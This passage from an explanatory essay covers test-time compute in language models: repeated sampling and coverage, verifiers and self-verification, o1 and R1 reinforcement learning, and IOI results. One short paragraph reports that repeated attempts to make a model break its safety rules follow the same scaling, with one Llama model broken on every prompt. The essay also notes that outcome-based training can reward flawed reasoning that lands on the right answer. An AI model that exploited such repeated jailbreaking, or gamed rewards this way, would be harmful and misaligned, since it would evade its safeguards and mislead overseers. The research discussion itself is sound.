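Fitting the formula to the two SWE-bench scores gives a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. Coverage would then be 32% with 10 samples, 50% with 100 and 65% with 1,000. The three tenfold increases, starting from one sample, add 16, 17 and 15 points, so the formula is almost log-linear over this range. Two points can't test the formula, but Brown and colleagues fitted it to full curves and found that it worked for most models and tasks, though poorly for some, including one model's formal proofs.

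The formula is puzzling because the chance of failing on any single problem falls exponentially with more tries, much faster than a power law such as k^b. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explain this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by looking at the hardest problems. After k samples, most of the problems still unsolved have a success chance per try below about 1/k. The unsolved share therefore shrinks at a rate that depends on how many problems have a success chance near zero.

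They prove that the share of problems left unsolved after k samples falls in proportion to k^(−s) if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(s−1), where p is the chance that one sample solves a problem. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. If success chances are spread evenly from zero upwards, s is 1, and halving the unsolved share takes twice as many samples. If s is 0.2, far more problems have success chances near zero, and halving the unsolved share takes 32 times as many samples.

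The same mathematics applies to repeated attempts to make a model break its safety rules. One Llama model broke them on every prompt within the available attempts, so it had no long tail of hard prompts, and the attack success rate rose faster than a power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes partly from benchmark design, since benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty. They also suspect selection bias, because researchers pay more attention to neat curves. If so, the exponent measured on one benchmark may be a poor guide to the exponent on another.

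### The gap between coverage and selection

Brown and colleagues then tried to find the correct samples without being told which they were. They used three methods: a majority vote, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems:

| | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.44% |
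| Best selection method | 40.50% | 41.41% |

Sampling a hundred times as many answers produced at least one correct answer for about 20 more problems, but the best method selected a correct answer for only about one more. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples. For many problems, fewer than one sample in a hundred was correct, and majority voting can't select answers that rare.

Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on GSM8K, to check whether the rare correct samples were lucky guesses with nothing in the reasoning to set them apart. More than 90% of the chains were sound, so a better verifier would have had valid reasoning to detect.

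The result is strong evidence against voting at this scale, but weaker evidence against verifiers in general. Brown and colleagues used a single off-the-shelf reward model. Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model for MATH, and its lead over voting was still growing at 1,860 samples.

The SWE-bench result has the same gap. The 56% counts an issue as solved if any of the 250 attempts passes the project's tests, but the model doesn't have those tests when it works on an issue. The figure therefore measures coverage, and comparing it with the 43% for a single attempt makes repeated sampling look better than it is. The tests are also unreliable for 11.3% of the issues, sometimes giving different results on the same code.

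Bradley Brown's Oxford thesis, *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (2025), addresses how to select an answer without the hidden tests. Its system has models write their own tests, runs the candidate edits on them, and then asks a model to choose among the edits that do best. With ten candidates per issue, this recovered more than half of the difference between the score for one attempt and full coverage. Like AlphaCode's clustering, the system uses the behaviour of code to choose among programs.

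### Checking each answer many times

Zhao and colleagues showed in February 2025, after o1's release, that an ordinary language model could choose much better among its own solutions if it used far more compute to check them. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to a problem. For each check, the model rewrote a solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and judged the solution correct or incorrect. A solution's score was the average of up to 50 of these verdicts. If the top solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

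In the case where 124 of 200 samples gave the answer "1", the single correct solution scored 98%. The best wrong answer scored 76%, and "1" scored 36%. The table gives the number of problems solved on each benchmark, alongside published results for o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024:

| | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
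|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Gemini, vote among 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Gemini, self-verification of 200 | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-preview, one answer | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

On the AIME, at least one of the 200 samples was correct for 11 of the 15 problems, so self-verification closed more than half of the gap between voting and coverage. These are small numbers from a single run, but the pattern also held on the larger benchmarks. On the AIME and LiveBench Reasoning, accuracy with self-verification kept rising with more samples after voting had levelled off.

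Zhao and colleagues also found that, among problems with at least one correct sample, selection became more accurate as the pool grew. This was surprising because a larger pool might be expected to add more ways to go wrong. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly and rigorously written, and so easier to verify. Cobbe and colleagues had found the opposite beyond 400 samples, but with a much weaker verifier that scored each solution only once.

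Verifying 200 solutions 50 times each, at about 13,000 tokens per check, takes 130 million tokens per question, which cost roughly $650 at the time. Discarding weak solutions after ten checks cut the cost to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier cut it to $12, with some loss of accuracy.

The method also depends on careful prompting. Without the rewriting step, the share of correct AIME solutions that the model wrongly rejected rose from 7% to 11%, and the share of incorrect ones it wrongly accepted rose from 7% to 12%. Zhao and colleagues also tested other models on especially difficult cases from their experiments, giving them pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the right one 43% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while o1-preview did so 84.5% of the time.

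## What o1 added

o1-preview's skill at picking out faulty solutions fits the little that OpenAI has disclosed about its training. In most earlier systems, something outside the answer did the checking, such as a vote, a verifier or a set of tests. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to improve the chain of thought itself. According to the announcement, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one isn't working. It does all this within a single sample. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the rewards, and it showed users only a summary of each chain of thought, partly for competitive reasons.

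### Learning from whole solutions

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a working recipe for this kind of training with its R1 model in January 2025. The model writes a group of solutions to a problem, and software gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm, GRPO, then computes an "advantage" for each solution:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

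Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

This method doesn't require anyone to label individual steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the reasoning can improve anyway. If sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer, sound chains of thought have a positive advantage on average and flawed ones a negative advantage. A habit such as rechecking a calculation therefore spreads if it makes right answers more common. Wen and colleagues give a similar explanation for why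 R1's chains grew longer during training. The method also rewards bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

The nearest precursor is *STaR* (2022), by Zelikman, Wu, Mu and Goodman. Their model wrote a chain of thought for each training problem, and they fine-tuned it on the chains that reached the correct answer and repeated the process. When the model failed a problem, they gave it the answer as a hint and had it write a chain leading to it. STaR comes close to a simple form of reinforcement learning in which correct solutions get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and no average reward is subtracted, so the model learns only from correct solutions. But STaR did not use wrong chains to make errors less likely, and its chains were short explanations with little room for backtracking.

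### One o1 answer against 64 from GPT-4o

OpenAI's results table for the 2024 AIME allows a direct comparison between this training and majority voting:

| | One sample | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

A single o1 answer scored 61 points higher than a vote among 64 answers from GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model. (The text of the announcement gives GPT-4o 12% with one sample, but that hardly matters here.)

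OpenAI did not say how many tokens either model used. If o1's chains were about 64 times as long as GPT-4o's answers, and both models used the same compute per token, the two methods used similar amounts of test-time compute. o1 had also received a lot of extra training. The table is therefore good evidence that the training worked, but it can't show that one long chain uses compute better than many short ones. It also leaves out GPT-4o's coverage, and some of the 64 answers may have been right on problems where the vote was wrong.

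The older methods still helped o1, whose score reached 93% with re-ranking. The benefit of voting varied by subject, though. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, voting added 5.5 points to GPT-4o's score and only 0.7 to o1's.

### The 2024 informatics olympiad

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares hand-built selection with further training. The test was the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where contestants have ten hours to solve six programming problems and can make up to 50 submissions per problem.

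For the first system, o1-ioi, OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming and added a pipeline much like AlphaCode's. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask of a problem. Software clustered the programs by output, then ranked them using test results and a learned scoring function. o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field, whereas 50 randomly chosen programs would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. The pipeline therefore closed only a little over a quarter of the gap between 156 and 362.

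o3, the successor to o1, scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions each and without the clustering pipeline. Like o1, it could run code while it was reasoning. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the outputs of the two. OpenAI's researchers had not designed this strategy for it. They say it emerged from reinforcement learning.

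This is the best evidence that training can replace hand-built selection, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because o3 had more training than o1-ioi and the version that took the IOI test had been trained on newer data. o3 also still used parallel sampling. OpenAI drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. The study reports no score for 50 random o3 samples, so we can't tell how much selecting by compute helped.

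The same study's Codeforces ratings show some of these effects separately. The extra programming training raised o1's rating from 1,673 to 1,807. Rejecting programs that failed the public examples raised it to 2,092, and the full selection strategy raised it to 2,214. Selection raised the rating by about three times as much as the extra training did. An early version of o3 reached 2,724.

### One long chain or many short ones

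Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used an open model to compare sequential and parallel compute more directly. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with long chains of thought from a Google reasoning model. They controlled its thinking time by cutting it off early or by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop, so that it continued. A majority vote among 64 samples from the original Qwen model did not match the fine-tuned model. But the two models were trained differently, so this comparison has the same weakness as OpenAI's table.

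Adding "Wait" raised the fine-tuned model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The gain flattened after about six additions, and further ones could send the model into loops. Muennighoff and colleagues got past this limit with parallel methods, either voting among 16 of the long reasoning chains or running a tree search guided by a process reward model.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical of long chains in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*. They sampled open reasoning models five times per question and found that correct solutions were shorter on average than incorrect ones. When they prompted models to keep revising for 40 more steps, some got worse and others improved briefly, then levelled off. Fewer than 10% of the models' answers changed from wrong to right. At equal token counts, drawing ten separate samples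 gave much better coverage than repeated revision.

Longer answers may be less accurate because models write more when they are stuck, not because the length itself causes errors. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) also found that the longest chain for a question was 5 to 19 points less accurate on average than a random one. Neither comparison shows how limiting length would affect accuracy. Zeng and colleagues did test this, and accuracy on AIME problems fell substantially when they capped answers below 16,000 tokens. Raising the cap above that brought little gain. The 40 revisions are also a weak test of o1's method, because the researchers prompted the models to revise but had not trained them to do it well.

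On some problems, no number of short chains can replace a long one. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a puzzle with two separate paths, each a string of linked points. The points have random labels, and the links appear in a jumbled list. Given one end of a path, the model must say which of two other points is the path's other end, which it can do by following the links. In a simplified model of reasoning where each step looks up one point's neighbours, L − 1 steps are enough for a path of L links. With (L − 2)/2 steps or fewer, the chance of a correct answer is exactly one half, and a vote among any number of such chains does not improve it.

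Their second puzzle adds junctions where the model can take a longer route. A chain with too few steps does only slightly better than guessing, and its advantage shrinks exponentially with the number of junctions. If each short chain is right 51% of the time, a majority vote needs about 460 chains to get the right answer two times in three. At 50.1%, it needs about 46,000. In experiments with small models trained on the task and with a distilled version of R1, making up for a slightly shorter chain also took far more samples.

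The exponential result holds for the simplified model of reasoning, and Mirtaheri and colleagues chose the puzzles to be hard for short chains. A school exam question usually doesn't need thousands of dependent steps. Still, the puzzles show how o1's approach could succeed where voting fails, since 64 chains that all stop halfway may contain no useful information about the answer.

Work from 2026 supports using both kinds of compute. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write a program, check it and revise it over several rounds. This supplied the training in revision that the models in the study by Zeng and colleagues lacked. On 456 hard contest problems, the results were:

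| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60,000 | 34% |
| Separate answers, ranked by the model | 160,000 | 45% |
| Repeated revision | 160,000 | 49% |
| Repeated revision | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 parallel chains of revisions | 7.6 million | 61% |

Revision scored higher than parallel sampling at every token budget when both used the same number of tokens, but its score stopped rising at 55%. Running several chains of revisions raised the score further, but took about 15 times as much compute. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that further progress requires more work on individual answers because parallel sampling takes more and more compute.

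### New abilities or better odds

o1's training might have taught it to solve new problems, or it might have made correct answers that were already possible more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used coverage to distinguish the two. They compared open models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better with one sample, sometimes by nearly 30 points. But with tens or hundreds of samples, the untrained base models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 samples.

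In one training run, accuracy with one sample rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage with 256 samples fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the model loses the ability to produce some others. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, increased coverage.

Even on this account, the training is valuable, because a model that gives the right answer on its first try needs no selection. But the training fell well short of this, since one sample from a trained model still scored more than 40 points below the base model's coverage with 256 samples.

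Wen and colleagues object that coverage counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. They therefore counted a sample as correct only if its reasoning was also sound. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 samples. The advantage was less clear on easier mathematics problems, and there was none on Minerva.

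Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning, though they ran each check several times and reviewed some difficult cases by hand. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model ever solved, and found sound reasoning for 24 of 25. On the AIME, they found it for five of the six problems they could judge, which is too small a sample to settle the matter for that test.

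A second reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained for longer and on more varied tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team found new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss of coverage.

Programming is a better check because a random guess almost never passes a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, but Zhang and colleagues did not. After reinforcement learning on writing programs, the Zhang model's coverage with 256 samples was about 73%, compared with 57% to 59% for earlier stages of the same model. The comparison starts from a model already fine-tuned on worked solutions, not the raw base model, but it shows that reinforcement learning can widen coverage.

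The disagreement is partly about which problems the model practises on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem the model never solves produces no reward to learn from, as in the case of 16 wrong answers above. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can get around this by practising simpler skills and then combining them. If a problem has 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right half the time solves it about once in a million tries. If practice on easier problems raises that to 90% per step, the model solves it 12% of the time, which is in practice a new ability.

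These studies show that both effects are possible, but not how much each contributed to o1. They all used open models, mostly much smaller than OpenAI's, and the o1 announcement gives no coverage curves for o1 and its base model.

### Sampling on top of reasoning models

The older methods remain useful with reasoning models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (October 2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues used them to reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems. Their system, GenCluster, used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to write 5,000 programs for each of 39 subtasks. It grouped the programs by their outputs, as AlphaCode had done, but then held a tournament in which the model compared programs from different groups in pairs. Under the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem, GenCluster scored 446.75, about ten points above the best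 silver medallist. Random selection from the same programs scored 300.10.

AlphaCode's rule of starting with the largest cluster did no better than random selection, presumably because correct programs were too rare to form large clusters. Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning did worse, scoring 277.36. Within a cluster, however, using the longest solution as its representative in the tournament added 40 points over a random choice.

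Writing the programs took 7.3 billion tokens, or about 37,000 per program, and the tournament took another 7.3 billion. GenCluster therefore relied on both long chains of thought and thousands of samples. OpenAI's system scored 533.29 at the 2025 IOI, but OpenAI had not disclosed its method or how much compute it used.

For everyday use, a few extra samples can help, but a better model may be cheaper. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five low-cost reasoning models in October 2026. On 100 programming problems, each model drew two answers, and the one that passed more public examples was kept. This gained 31 correct results across the five models and lost none. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved from 76.7% to 86.7% when it wrote three answers and chose among them, which cost 18 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5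 scored 95% with a single answer, which cost 10 cents.
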